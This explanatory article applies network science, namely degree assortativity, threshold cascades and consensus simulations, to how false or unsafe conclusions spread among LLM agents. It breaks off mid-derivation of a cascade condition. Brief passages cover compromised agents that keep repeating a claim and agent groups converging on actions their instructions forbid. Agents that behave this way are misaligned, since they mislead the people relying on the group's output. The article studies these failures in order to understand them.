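# Degree assortativity and the spread of shared wrong conclusions in multi-agent AI systems

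## What do assortativity, thresholds and consensus mean for a group of AI agents?

Degree assortativity measures whether the members of a network with many links tend to link to each other or to members with few. Researchers have studied it mostly in networks of people, computers and cells, partly because it affects how far a disease or a belief can spread. Groups of AI agents that read each other's messages form networks too. In one simulation, simple agents copied an opinion once enough of their contacts held it, and assortative networks reached agreement less often than others. Whether that result applies to AI agents, and to false or unsafe conclusions, depends first on what assortativity, thresholds and consensus mean for such a group.

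### The group, its joint answer and its mistakes

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task, and some can read what others write. The communication graph records which agents read which others' messages. Developers usually fix it in advance, and common toolkits such as LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have settings for it. *MESA* (2026), a paper on securing the channels between agents, cautions that the declared graph only determines which messages are possible, while routing and the task determine which ones shape the final output.

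*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a small working example in which seven agents judge whether a claim from the fact-checking site Snopes is true. Each agent writes a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short justification. In one family of designs, every agent then reads its contacts' reports and revises its own, for up to ten rounds or until all seven agree. If they still disagree at the end, the majority verdict becomes the group's. In another design, six agents report once to a central agent, which decides the group's verdict.

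Most work is messier than judging claims from a fact-checking site, which come with an answer key. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of a false claim that can still be used in these messier cases. It tracks a single minimal claim and counts it as false if it contradicts the task's external reference, such as a verified tool output (a factuality error), or if it contradicts or lacks support in the instructions, messages and documents the agent had in front of it (a faithfulness error). An agent that accurately repeats a colleague's false claim can therefore be faithful to its evidence and still wrong, so checking each agent against its own context will miss some errors passed between agents. Departing from explicit instructions also counts as unfaithful, so the definition covers unsafe conclusions, such as when a group agrees on an action its instructions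 forbid, even if all its facts are right.

Xie and colleagues also explain what counts as adopting a claim. Repeating the words is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose the false claim is that a project needs version 2 of a software library. An agent adopts it by writing code that works only with version 2, but not by quoting the claim in order to reject it.

### Measuring degree assortativity

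An agent's degree is its number of contacts, and a hub is an agent with far more contacts than most. In 2002 Newman, in *Assortative mixing in networks*, proposed the measure that network scientists still use. Write $j$ and $k$ for the degrees of the two agents at the ends of a link, and let angle brackets stand for the average over all links. Then

$$r = \frac{\langle jk\rangle - \left\langle \tfrac{1}{2}(j+k)\right\rangle^2}{\left\langle \tfrac{1}{2}(j^2+k^2)\right\rangle - \left\langle \tfrac{1}{2}(j+k)\right\rangle^2}$$

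The assortativity coefficient $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link, and it runs from −1 to 1. Its numerator is positive when high-degree nodes link to each other more often than chance would produce, and its denominator is the variance of degree across link ends. A network is assortative if $r$ is above zero, disassortative if it is below zero, and neutral if it is near zero. Newman found an $r$ of 0.363 for physicists who had written papers together and −0.189 for the Internet.

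Han and colleagues used a seven-agent tree with one root, two agents below it and four leaves. The root has degree 2, the middle agents have degree 3 and the leaves have degree 1. Two of the six links join agents of degrees 2 and 3, and the other four join agents of degrees 3 and 1.

- The average product is (2 × 6 + 4 × 3) / 6 = 4.
- The average of the half-sums is (2 × 2.5 + 4 × 2) / 6 = 13/6, and its square is 169/36.
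- The average of the half-sums of squares is (2 × 6.5 + 4 × 5) / 6 = 33/6, or 198/36.

So $r$ = (144 − 169) / (198 − 169) = −25/29, about −0.86. The same steps give the other common designs:

| Design, with links read as two-way | Degrees at the ends of the links | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Star of $n$ agents | all join $n-1$ and 1 | −1 |
| Chain of $n$ agents | two join 1 and 2, the rest 2 and 2 | $-1/(n-2)$; −0.2 for seven |
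| Binary tree, 7 agents | two join 2 and 3, four join 3 and 1 | −25/29 ≈ −0.86 |
| Binary tree, 15 agents | two join 2 and 3, four join 3 and 3, eight join 3 and 1 | −81/157 ≈ −0.52 |
| Ring | all join 2 and 2 | undefined |
| Complete graph | all join $n-1$ and $n-1$ | undefined |

In a ring or a complete graph, every agent has the same degree, so the variance in degree is zero and the assortativity formula gives zero divided by zero. This makes assortativity undefined, which is different from neutral. Comparing rings with complete graphs can therefore show the effect of density but not of assortativity.

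With so few agents, the assortativity coefficient $r$ is also sensitive to small changes. Deleting one of the 21 links in a seven-agent complete graph changes $r$ from undefined to −1/3. *When Is Degree Enough?* (2026), a mathematical paper on assortative networks, explains that, in general, small changes in who meets whom can change $r$ a lot when degrees are nearly equal on one side of the links.

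What $r$ adds to a list of degrees shows up best when the degrees stay put. In the seven-agent tree, cut the link between the root and one middle agent, and the link between the other middle agent and one of its leaves. Now join the two middle agents to each other, and the root to the loose leaf. Everyone has as many contacts as before, yet $r$ has risen from −0.86 to −13/29, about −0.45, because the two best-connected agents now talk directly. Newman generated test networks by repeating swaps of this kind many thousands of times. A clean test of assortativity among AI agents would need them too, since a switch from a star to a ring changes the degrees along with everything else. (A star allows no such swap: only one network has its degrees.)

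The values in the table treat every link as two-way, but links in agent designs are often one-way. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* gives a directed version of $r$, which correlates the sender's out-degree (the number of agents who hear it) with the reader's in-degree (the number of agents it hears). In the tree of Han and colleagues, messages travel only upward. Each sender reports to one agent and each reader hears two, so neither degree varies across links and the directed $r$ is undefined. It is also undefined for the one-way star and the one-way chain. *When Is Degree Enough?* allows all four pairings of in- and out-degree, which can give different values of $r$. A statement that an agent network "has $r$ = −0.86" is therefore incomplete without the direction of the links.

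The same name can also refer to different designs. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of biased agents in five-agent networks, each agent in a chain sees only the decision of the agent just before it. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), which also used the fifteen-agent tree, each agent in a chain sees the answers of everyone before it, so the chain is a complete graph if the direction of the links is ignored.

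### Similar degree and similar kind

Assortative mixing by degree is one case of a wider pattern in which similar agents are linked. Links may also join agents that share some other attribute, such as language or age for people, or the underlying model for AI agents. This tendency is usually called homophily, and the literature often treats the two as the same. For example, Dodds (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Assortativity and Mixing* that social networks tend to be assortative by degree, and adds "homophily" in brackets.

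Newman suggested that sociable people may prefer other sociable people, but only as one possible explanation. Another was how coauthorship links are counted. Everyone who signs a paper with twenty authors gains nineteen links, all to people who also have at least nineteen links. This raises $r$ even if nobody prefers well-connected coauthors.

Newman defined a separate coefficient for attributes. It is the share of links that join two agents of the same kind, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. The two coefficients can differ widely, as a network of eight agents shows. One hub and its three outer agents run on model A, another hub and its three outer agents run on model B, and the two hubs are linked. Six of the seven links join agents with the same model, compared with half expected by chance, so the attribute coefficient is (6/7 −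 1/2) / (1/2) = 5/7, or about 0.71. The degree coefficient is $r$ = −0.75, because six of the seven links run between a hub with four contacts and an outer agent with one. If the two sets of outer agents swap models, every link joins agents with different models and the attribute coefficient drops to −1, while the degree coefficient stays at −0.75.

Evidence that agents built on the same model reinforce each other's errors would be evidence about homophily, but not direct evidence about assortativity by degree.

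### The threshold rule

Much of the theory linking network shape to agreement rests on the sociological idea of a threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. In a crowd of a hundred people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the riot grows one person at a time until all hundred have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, even though the crowd would be nearly identical. Granovetter thought the same reasoning applied to rumours, where the threshold is a person's credulity. Some people believe a story on first hearing, and others need to hear it from several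 sources.

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applies his rule to a network, where an agent with $k$ contacts adopts once at least a fraction $\phi$ of them have adopted. One contact is a fraction $1/k$ of the total, so an agent is vulnerable, meaning that one adopting contact is enough to tip it, exactly when $\phi \le 1/k$. With equal thresholds, low-degree agents tip more easily than hubs, because each message is a larger share of what they hear.

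In this example, five agents form a two-way star, and each has a threshold of 0.4. A false claim starts with one or more of them. We assume for now that an agent that adopts the claim never drops it.

- One outer agent starts with the claim. The hub sees one adopter among four contacts, or 0.25, and does not move. The error stays where it was.
- Two outer agents start with it. The hub sees 0.5 and adopts, and the remaining two, whose only contact is the hub, follow.
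- The hub starts with it. All four outer agents adopt in the next round.

If the hub's threshold is lowered to 0.25 and the other thresholds stay the same, a single outer agent can convert the group, so one threshold determines the outcome, as in Granovetter's square.

### Agents that can change their minds

Watts assumed that an agent never drops an opinion it has adopted. *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks* (Como, Rossi and Fagnani, 2018) compares this irreversible rule with a reversible one, in which an agent checks its contacts every round and drops the opinion if too few of them hold it. Suppose the claim again starts at the hub of the five-agent star, and all agents update simultaneously under the reversible rule. In the first round, the four outer agents adopt the claim, while the hub drops it because none of its contacts held it. In the second round, the hub adopts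 it again and the outer agents drop it. The group alternates between these two states forever, whereas under the irreversible rule all five agents held the wrong conclusion after one round.

Como and colleagues proved that the irreversible process is the same as the reversible one if the agents that start with the opinion have a threshold of zero, so that nothing they hear can change their minds. If such a committed agent is at the hub of the star, the outer agents adopt its opinion and keep it, even though each remains free to change. A compromised AI agent that repeats its claim whatever it reads is committed in this sense, whereas an agent that makes a one-off mistake may abandon it after reading what the others say.

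Language-model agents can reverse their answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) categorizes failures in agents' conversation logs, including answers that oscillate and answers that drift between rounds for no evident reason. But it also reports 571 logs in which an early answer or a dominant advocate set the group's course and later rounds failed to change it, which looks much more like the irreversible case. Neither rule seems safe to assume for every group.

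Agents may also give weight to their own previous answer, which the simple reversible rule leaves out. In Han and colleagues' multi-round experiment, the software does this by formula. At the setting that mostly worked best, an agent's own verdict counts 0.75 and each contact's counts 0.25, both multiplied by the stated confidence. The agent takes whichever side has at least half the total, with ties going to "false". If only the hub of the five-agent star starts with the error and all agents are equally confident, each outer agent gives the error a weight of 0.25 out of 1 and keeps its own answer. The hub gives its error 0.75 out of 1.75, which is under half, and drops it. The error disappears in one round, whereas in the earlier examples it spread to every agent in this network or oscillated without end.

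### Agreement and error

A cascade is a chain of adoptions that starts from one or more seeds, the agents that hold the opinion at the start. A large cascade can still stop well short of reaching every agent; Watts called a cascade global if it reached a fixed fraction of a very large network. A consensus is a final state in which all or nearly all agents hold the same opinion, however they came to hold it. Five copies of one model that make the same mistake before reading any messages are in consensus without a cascade. Xie and colleagues define false consensus as a state in which the average share of agents holding the false claim passes a set level and stays above it for several rounds, which excludes the star network that keeps swinging between opinions.

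Assortativity, thresholds and consensus are all defined without reference to whether an answer is correct. A threshold rule works the same way for a correct answer and a false one, so a network that helps agents agree may be helping them agree on the right answer. The chance of a wrong consensus is the chance of reaching any consensus multiplied by the chance that a consensus, once reached, is wrong. Changing the network can raise one of these chances and lower the other. Suppose one network reaches consensus in 90% of runs and 10% of those consensuses are wrong, while another reaches it in 60% of runs and 20% are wrong. The first network reaches consensus more often but reaches a wrong one less often, in 9% of runs compared with 12%.

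Han and colleagues found something similar. In their tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, agents in a ring with two contacts each took an average of 5.1 rounds to become unanimous, and the group was right 79% of the time. In a complete graph, they took 3.4 rounds and were right 85% of the time. However, a larger share of the denser groups' mistakes were made with high confidence.

A group can produce a wrong output without reaching consensus. In *Corrupting Ties*, the fully connected group of five agents decides by majority vote, so three mistaken agents can outvote two correct ones. The chain uses its last agent's decision, so the output is wrong whenever that agent is wrong. A network that makes consensus less likely may therefore leave the chance of a wrong output unchanged or even raise it. Nor is a wrong output necessarily more likely in a network that makes consensus more likely.

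## Why did assortative mixing make consensus less likely in simulation?

*Effects of Assortativity on Consensus Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Mutlu and Garibay, 2020) reports a simulation in which assortative networks reached consensus less often than others. Its agents are much simpler than language models. Each one holds opinion 0 or opinion 1 and changes it based only on how many of its contacts hold each opinion. These rules are simple enough to work out parts of the result by hand, including how much of it may come from one detail of the thresholds.

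### How the simulation works

Each network has 1,000 agents, with links running one way, from sender to reader. Every agent reads 17 others, so the in-degree is constant. The out-degrees follow a power law, so most agents have few readers and a handful of hubs have very many. The layout and the update rule come from *Social contagion with degree-dependent thresholds* (Lee and Holme, 2016). Lee and Holme reasoned that people can follow only a limited number of others, while influence is very unequal.

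Mutlu and Garibay then rewired the networks until $r$ was −0.1, 0 or 0.1. They used an algorithm from *Construction and properties of assortative random networks*, which Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov designed for two-way links. Each step picks two links at random and ranks the four agents at their ends by degree. To raise $r$, it links the top two agents to each other and the bottom two to each other. To lower $r$, it links the top agent to the bottom one and the middle two to each other. The algorithm skips any step that would duplicate an existing link. Every agent keeps its degree, so bigger hubs cannot cause a difference between the rewired networks.

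With one-way links, joining the two highest-ranked agents can change their degrees. If both are senders, one has to become a reader, so it loses an outgoing link and gains an incoming one. A directed swap has to exchange only the readers to keep degrees fixed. For example, Puravankara and Veetil (2026), in *Assortativity and the Distribution of Spectral Gaps in Directed Networks*, replace the links $a \to b$ and $c \to d$ with $a \to d$ and $c \to b$, so that everyone sends and reads as much as before. Mutlu and Garibay intended to keep all degrees fixed, but the assortative swap they describe would not do so in a directed network. Their code may have handled this correctly even though their description does not.

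It also matters which version of $r$ they changed. *Edge direction and the structure of networks* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2009) defines four for directed networks. Three involve an in-degree, so they are undefined when every agent has 17 incoming links. Unless Mutlu and Garibay ignored direction, their $r$ must be the correlation between the sender's and the reader's out-degrees. A positive value then means hubs read other hubs more often than they would by chance.

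At the start, each agent has opinion 1 with probability $p$, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across the experiments, and otherwise has opinion 0. Each agent $i$ has a threshold $\phi_i$ between 0.5 and 1. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one agent at random. Call its current opinion $s_i$.
2. Take the average opinion $\bar{o}_i$ of the agents it reads.
3. If $s_i = 0$ and $\bar{o}_i - s_i > \phi_i$, switch the agent to 1. If $s_i = 1$ and $\bar{o}_i - s_i < -\phi_i$, switch it to 0.
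4. Stop once no agent can switch any more.

Under this rule, agents can switch back to an earlier opinion. An agent with 17 incoming links and a threshold of 0.5 switches when at least 9 of those contacts disagree with it, and an agent with a threshold of 0.75 needs 13. No agent is vulnerable in Watts's sense, because one dissenting contact is never enough. The simulation therefore shows how opinions change in a population where many agents hold each opinion, not how far one agent's error can spread.

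Because the starting opinions are random, $r$ doesn't affect an agent's first decision if no other agent has changed its opinion yet. With $p$ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.75, an agent with opinion 0 has a 39% chance of finding at least 13 contacts with opinion 1, while an agent with opinion 1 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding at least 13 with opinion 0. The initial majority therefore starts to grow immediately on any of the networks. Assortativity can matter only later, once agents have begun to resemble those they read.

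### Less consensus, but not simply slower agreement

Mutlu and Garibay found that the population was much less likely to reach consensus when the network was assortative than when it was disassortative or neutral. They based this on box plots of the average final opinion, which lay closer to 0 or 1 in disassortative and neutral networks, and did not count how many runs ended in consensus.

The time until all agents fixed their opinions followed a different pattern, and was slightly shorter at $r$ = 0 than at −0.1 or 0.1. If assortativity only slowed agreement, the disassortative networks should have settled at least as fast as the neutral ones.

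A population can also settle while it is still divided. *Absorbing states of zero-temperature Glauber dynamics in random networks* (2011) studied a related rule, in which agents follow the local majority, starting from an even split. Almost all runs on very large random networks stopped short of consensus, so the authors concluded that "consensus time" was an unsuitable measure. A short settling time in Mutlu and Garibay's model could mean either quick agreement or an early deadlock.

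### Why might separating the hubs prevent agreement?

A plausible explanation is that assortative wiring separates hubs from agents with few readers, and the two groups then settle on different opinions. Hubs read more hubs and the rest read more of each other, whereas in a neutral network both groups read much the same mix of sources, which pulls them in the same direction. This is an interpretation, since box plots of the average opinion cannot show which agents disagreed.

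Once two blocks disagree, high thresholds make the split hard to undo. Suppose all the hubs hold opinion 0 and everyone else holds opinion 1. If a hub has 17 links and nine are to other hubs, only eight are to agents with opinion 1. Even with the lowest threshold, 0.5, it needs nine such links to switch, so it never does.

A small block can also start with an unusual majority by chance. With $p$ = 0.6, a block of 20 hubs starts with more 0s than 1s in about 13% of runs, while this almost never happens to the other 980 agents. If the hubs mostly read each other, that majority can persist. But an $r$ of 0.1 is too weak to separate the blocks fully, so this example exaggerates what probably happened.

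The best support comes from simulations of another model, the naming game, in which agents invent names for an object and pass them on until everyone uses the same one. In *Disassortative mixing accelerates consensus in the naming game*, Yang and Wang (2015) rewired networks of 5,000 agents to values of $r$ between about −0.24 and 0.2, again without changing any degrees. Agents in assortative networks understood each other most often at first, but clusters of agents with a shared word merged later, so global consensus took longer. The difference between assortative and disassortative networks grew with population size. A tenfold larger population needed about 22 times as many steps at $r$ = −0.1 and about 25 times as many at $r$ = 0.1. Everyone eventually agrees in this game, but clusters that are slow to merge here may never merge under a threshold rule.

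D'Agostino, Scala and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness and Assortativity for Diffusion-like Processes in Scale-free Networks*, found something similar for diffusion, where a quantity spreads gradually along links. With degrees fixed, the slowest part of the process took up to 80% longer on the most assortative networks than on the most disassortative.

Other models give less support:

- In the voter model, an agent copies one contact at a time. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) compared networks with and without degree correlations and found consensus times within 15% of each other. How unequal the degrees were mattered much more.
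- *Impact of degree mixing pattern on consensus formation in social networks* (2014) used a model in which people average their contacts' opinions. In a Twitter network, non-random mixing by degree slowed consensus, which fits the finding that settling was fastest at $r$ = 0 but does not single out assortative mixing.
- Chacoma, Kuperman and Mato (2017), in *Dynamical and Topological Aspects of Consensus Formation in Complex Networks*, had agents walk across a network and sometimes adopt an opinion that two others at the same node shared. On networks with large hubs, a weak consensus emerged when mixing was strongly assortative or strongly disassortative, and none emerged when it was neutral.

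The model with walking agents is the least similar to multi-agent AI systems, because its agents meet new partners at every node while agents in a communication graph keep the same contacts. Still, its result shows that the effect of $r$ is not always in the same direction.

Puravankara and Veetil most directly challenge the idea of separate blocks. They studied the first spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix of links. A linear process on the network approaches its long-run state faster when this gap is wider, and tightly separated communities usually make it narrow. Assortative rewiring widened the gap to about 2.6 times its original size, while disassortative rewiring shrank it to 0.83 times. So linking hubs together does not necessarily split a network into slow-merging communities.

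This may not carry over to Mutlu and Garibay's networks. Assortative rewiring tends to widen the gap by raising the largest eigenvalue, but if every agent has exactly 17 incoming links, that eigenvalue stays at 17 after any rewiring. A threshold rule is also not linear, and the theory of such rules is incomplete. *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models* (2026) lists the effect of unequal degrees on unanimity as an open question, though "assortative" there refers to communities rather than degrees.

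Another possibility is that something besides $r$ is responsible. Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov found that their rewiring also increases clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to be linked to each other, and lengthens the paths between agents. In a network of 100,000 nodes, the average distance was about 6 links without degree correlations and grew roughly a hundredfold near the maximum assortativity. The changes at $r$ = 0.1 would be much smaller, but clustering and distance can still change even when each agent keeps the same number of links.

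### Do more varied thresholds strengthen the effect?

Mutlu and Garibay report that their results are more pronounced when thresholds are more heterogeneous. They measure heterogeneity by $N_{th}$, the number of distinct threshold values, spaced evenly from 0.5 to 1. With $N_{th}$ = 2, half the agents have a threshold of 0.5 and the other half have 1. With $N_{th}$ = 5, the values are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.

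Raising $N_{th}$ also increases the share of agents that can change their opinion. Under the rule as printed, an agent switches only if the gap between its opinion and its contacts' average exceeds its threshold. The gap cannot exceed 1, so an agent with a threshold of 1 keeps its starting opinion even when all 17 contacts disagree. These effectively committed agents make up $1/N_{th}$ of the population.

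These immovable agents limit how close the population can get to consensus. On average, a share $(1-p)/N_{th}$ of all agents starts with opinion 0 and can never leave it, so the average final opinion cannot exceed $1 - (1-p)/N_{th}$. The variance of the thresholds, meanwhile, is

$$\frac{1}{48}\cdot\frac{N_{th}+1}{N_{th}-1},$$

which falls as $N_{th}$ rises. By this more usual measure, the thresholds become less heterogeneous.

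| $N_{th}$ | Agents that can never switch | Highest possible average opinion at $p$ = 0.7 | Variance of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.997 | 0.021 |

For agents with 17 incoming links, raising $N_{th}$ from 10 to 100 creates no new kinds of agent. At both values, each agent either needs between 9 and 17 dissenting contacts to switch or never switches. The largest change is in the share that never switches, which falls from 10% to 1%.

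Results from a companion paper suggest that these immovable agents matter a lot. Mutlu and Ivan Garibay's *The Degree-Dependent Threshold Model* (2020) used the same rule but gave agents with higher degrees higher thresholds. When thresholds depended on in-degree and $p$ was 0.7, the average final opinion was 0.8412 with $N_{th}$ = 2 and 0.9742 with $N_{th}$ = 100. The paper concluded that heterogeneity helps a population reach consensus, partly because fewer agents then have a threshold of 1. But the highest possible averages are 0.85 and 0.997, so the population was already very close to its limit with $N_{th}$ = 2. The limit rose by 0.147 and the average by 0.133, so having fewer immovable agents could account for the entire improvement.

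These agents may not have been truly immovable. In a worked example, Mutlu and Ivan Garibay say that an agent with a threshold of 1 switches if all its contacts disagree, but under the strict inequality in their rule it would never switch. The average of 0.8412, just under the limit of 0.85, fits the strict inequality better.

In the assortativity experiment, the drop in the share of immovable agents could make $r$ look more important at high $N_{th}$. Immovable agents on both sides keep every network somewhat divided, so the wiring makes less difference when there are more of them. The size of this effect depends on which values of $N_{th}$ Mutlu and Garibay compared. Their text gives 5 and 10, but their figure caption gives 5 and 100, so the immovable share would fall from 20% to either 10% or 1%.

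The basic finding survives this criticism, because the share of immovable agents is the same at all three values of $r$ when $N_{th}$ is fixed. The claim that heterogeneity amplifies it is much weaker. A better test would keep every threshold below 16/17, so that no agent needs unanimous opposition, and vary only the spread of the thresholds. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* (Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2015) varied the standard deviation of thresholds directly, though in a model where an opinion spreads from a set of initiators. For a given number of initiators, the cascade was largest at a particular variance, rather than growing steadily as the variance increased.

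Consensus in this model has to mean near-agreement, because some agents can never switch opinions. At $p$ = 0.7 and $N_{th}$ = 100, there are ten such agents, and all ten start with the same opinion in fewer than 3% of runs, so unanimity is impossible in the rest.

### When hubs are harder to persuade

Hubs can also prevent agreement if they have high thresholds, even without assortative wiring. Lee and Holme ranked agents by their number of readers and set

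$$\phi_i = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{R_i}{N-1} + \frac{3-\beta}{4},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $R_i$ runs from 0 for the agent with the fewest readers to $N-1$ for the biggest hub. At $\beta$ = 1, thresholds rise from 0.5 for the least-read agent to 1 for the biggest hub. At $\beta$ = −1, they run the other way. The average is always 0.75, so only the match between influence and stubbornness changes.

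In the simulations, 60% of agents started with opinion 1. When $\beta$ was negative, the hubs switched early and drew most of the population towards opinion 1. When $\beta$ was above about 0.4, the population ended with a mixture of opinions, and larger populations were more mixed.

At $\beta$ = 1, the most-read 12% of agents switch only if all 17 of their contacts disagree. For a hub that starts with opinion 0, the chance of this is initially $0.6^{17}$, or about 1 in 6,000. Many hubs therefore keep sharing their starting opinion with a large audience, and agents with lower thresholds keep seeing both opinions.

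Mutlu and Ivan Garibay looked for evidence that thresholds rise with degree. In about 30 million tweets about cybersecurity events, users were less likely to retweet if they had more followers or followed more accounts. This is weak evidence about persuasion, since someone who follows thousands of accounts may never see a given tweet. Their simulations were more likely to reach consensus, but took longer to settle, when thresholds depended on in-degree rather than out-degree.

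Population size strongly affected the results in the in-degree version. At $p$ = 0.7, the average final opinion was 0.948 with 1,000 agents but 0.7155 with 5,000, barely above its starting value. Size had very little effect in the out-degree version, which has the same network layout as the assortativity experiment. Even so, findings from 1,000 agents may not apply to a team of seven.

### Do the Reddit data support the result?

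Mutlu and Garibay also measured degree assortativity in three subreddits, the topic-based forums that make up Reddit, and found values of −0.0384, −0.0588 and −0.1107. These values motivated the simulation by showing that $r$ varies within a single platform. They do little to test its main result, because none of the three communities is assortative, and communities on different topics differ in many ways besides how their members are connected.

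The researchers used sentiment, whether a text sounds positive or negative, as a stand-in for opinion. Their tool's word list consists mainly of adjectives common in customer reviews, according to Debian's *07-sentiment.py*, an example file distributed with the tool. Such a list suits customer reviews better than political arguments. For example, "It is terrible that anyone opposes this law" sounds negative, but its author supports the law.

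The values of $r$ themselves look plausible. *Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform* (2024) also found little sign of assortativity between Reddit users, whereas reply networks on Twitter and Facebook are typically strongly disassortative. The paper's suggested explanation is that Reddit users see whatever comes up in their subreddits rather than posts from accounts they have chosen.

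The simulated range of $r$, from −0.1 to 0.1, covers nearly all of the range across the three subreddits, but it is only about a third as wide as the gap between Newman's values for the Internet and for physics coauthors. Common designs for AI agents lie far outside it, at −1 for a star and −0.86 for a seven-agent tree with two-way links. Three values of $r$ are also too few to tell whether consensus falls gradually as assortativity rises or drops suddenly somewhere above zero.

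A small change in $r$ can reflect a lot of rewiring. Puravankara and Veetil note that in large networks with very unequal degrees, the lowest possible value of Newman's coefficient approaches zero. In their experiments with 20,000 nodes, about 200,000 disassortative rewirings moved a related coefficient only from 0.026 to −0.128. So the simulated differences aren't trivial just because the range of $r$ is narrow, but the narrow range does make them a poor basis for predictions about star and tree networks.

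### Does less consensus mean fewer wrong conclusions?

The simulation doesn't mark either opinion as true. The chance of a wrong consensus is $P(\text{consensus})$ times $P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{consensus})$, and the finding about assortativity concerns only the first factor. The second depends mostly on $p$, because the opinion that starts with a clear majority usually wins. The update rule is also symmetric, so swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns a run with $p$ = 0.7 into a run with $p$ = 0.3. The same network can therefore lead to a correct consensus or a wrong one, depending on which opinion most agents start with.

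In this invented example, a neutral network reaches consensus in 90% of runs and an assortative one in 60%. When there is a consensus, the initial majority wins 95% of the time.

| Agents that start out right | Outcome | Neutral network | Assortative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right consensus | 85.5% | 57% |
| 70% | Wrong consensus | 4.5% | 3% |
| 30% | Right consensus | 4.5% | 3% |
| 30% | Wrong consensus | 85.5% | 57% |

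The assortative network reaches a wrong consensus less often in both cases because it reaches consensus of any kind less often. When most agents start out right, it prevents 1.5 wrong consensuses per 100 runs but also 28.5 right ones. When most start out wrong, it prevents more wrong consensuses than right ones. Even the small benefit in the first case could disappear if assortativity also changes which answer wins. If a block of hubs that happened to start out wrong raised the share of consensuses that are wrong from 5% to more than 7.5%, the assortative network would produce more wrong consensuses than the neutral one.

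Lee and Holme interpreted $p$ as the probability of an outcome if everyone had full information. Under this interpretation, the initial majority is usually right and agreement is usually desirable. That assumption is reasonable for independent judges with decent evidence, but it fails for agents that share a misconception before they communicate, as several copies of one model may.

*Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2025) does count consensus on the truth separately, in a different model of opinion change. Such consensus was most likely in moderately connected networks with weak clustering, and less likely with heavy clustering or too many links. Since the standard rewiring algorithm raises clustering along with $r$, an experiment on how assortativity affects consensus on the truth would have to control for clustering as well as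 degree.

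## When does assortative mixing help a single error spread?

The consensus simulation starts with hundreds of agents on each side, but mistakes in a group of AI agents often start with one agent misreading a document that the rest read correctly. Unlike the simulation, theory suggests that in this case assortative mixing can spread an error that would die out in a neutral network.

Dodds and Payne (2009), in *Analysis of a threshold model of social contagion on degree-correlated networks*, analyzed Watts's threshold rule mathematically. One agent starts with the error, and agents that adopt it never drop it. Links run both ways, and the network is random apart from its agents' degrees and how those degrees mix. Dodds and Payne asked whether the error can reach a sizeable fraction of a very large network, how often it does, and how far it then spreads.

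### The vulnerable cluster

In a very large random network with few links per agent, short loops are rare, so an agent near the seed hears the error from at most one contact during the early rounds. Only a vulnerable agent, which a single contact can tip, will adopt the error and pass it on.

Whether an error can take off depends on how the vulnerable agents are connected when all other agents are removed from the network. If they form only small, separate clusters, the error soon runs out of agents to convert. If one connected cluster holds a fixed share of the network, however large the network gets, a mistake anywhere in that cluster converts all of it. Physicists call the appearance of such a cluster percolation. An error that starts just outside the cluster can also spread through it. Once the cluster has adopted the error, agents that need two or three adopters among their contacts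 may convert too.

When all thresholds are equal, the vulnerable agents are the ones with few contacts. Assortative mixing tends to link them to each other, while disassortative mixing tends to surround them with hubs, which don't adopt an error when only one of their contacts has.

### The condition for global spreading

An error spreads if each agent that adopts it passes it on to more than one other agent on average, and dwindles if the average is below one. This average depends on how many contacts each adopter has, so the calculation has to track agents of each degree separately.

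Dodds and Payne describe the mixing with a matrix whose entry $e_{jk}$ is the probability that a randomly chosen link runs from an agent with $j$ other links to an agent with $k$ other links. They count the other links because an error arrives along one link and can leave only along the rest. The sum $q_j = \sum_k e_{jk}$ is the probability that a random link end belongs to an agent with $j$ other links, and $b_k$ is the probability that an agent with $k$ contacts is vulnerable.

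Now follow a link from a convert with $j$ other links. It leads to an agent with $k$ other links with probability $e_{jk}/q_j$. That agent has $k+1$ contacts in all, so it adopts with probability $b_{k+1}$, which opens $k$ new links for the error to travel along. Multiplying these gives

$$M_{jk} = \frac{e_{jk}}{q_j}\, b_{k+1}\, k.$$

A single error can spread globally if its long-run growth factor per step, the largest eigenvalue of $M$, exceeds 1. Dodds gives an equivalent form of this condition in the lecture slides. The paper instead puts the tipping point where the determinant of $A$ is zero. Here $A_{jk} = \delta_{jk}q_k - k\,b_{k+1}\,e_{jk}$, and $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise.

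The assortativity coefficient $r$ summarizes the matrix $e_{jk}$ in one number, so two networks can have the same degrees and the same $r$ but different growth factors.

### A network of agents with three or four contacts

Dodds and Payne solved one case exactly. Four sevenths of the agents have three contacts, and three sevenths have four. Every agent has a threshold of 1/3, so a three-contact agent adopts after one of its contacts does, while a four-contact agent needs two. Each type has half of all link ends, so a link from a three-contact agent leads to another three-contact agent with probability $(1+r)/2$.

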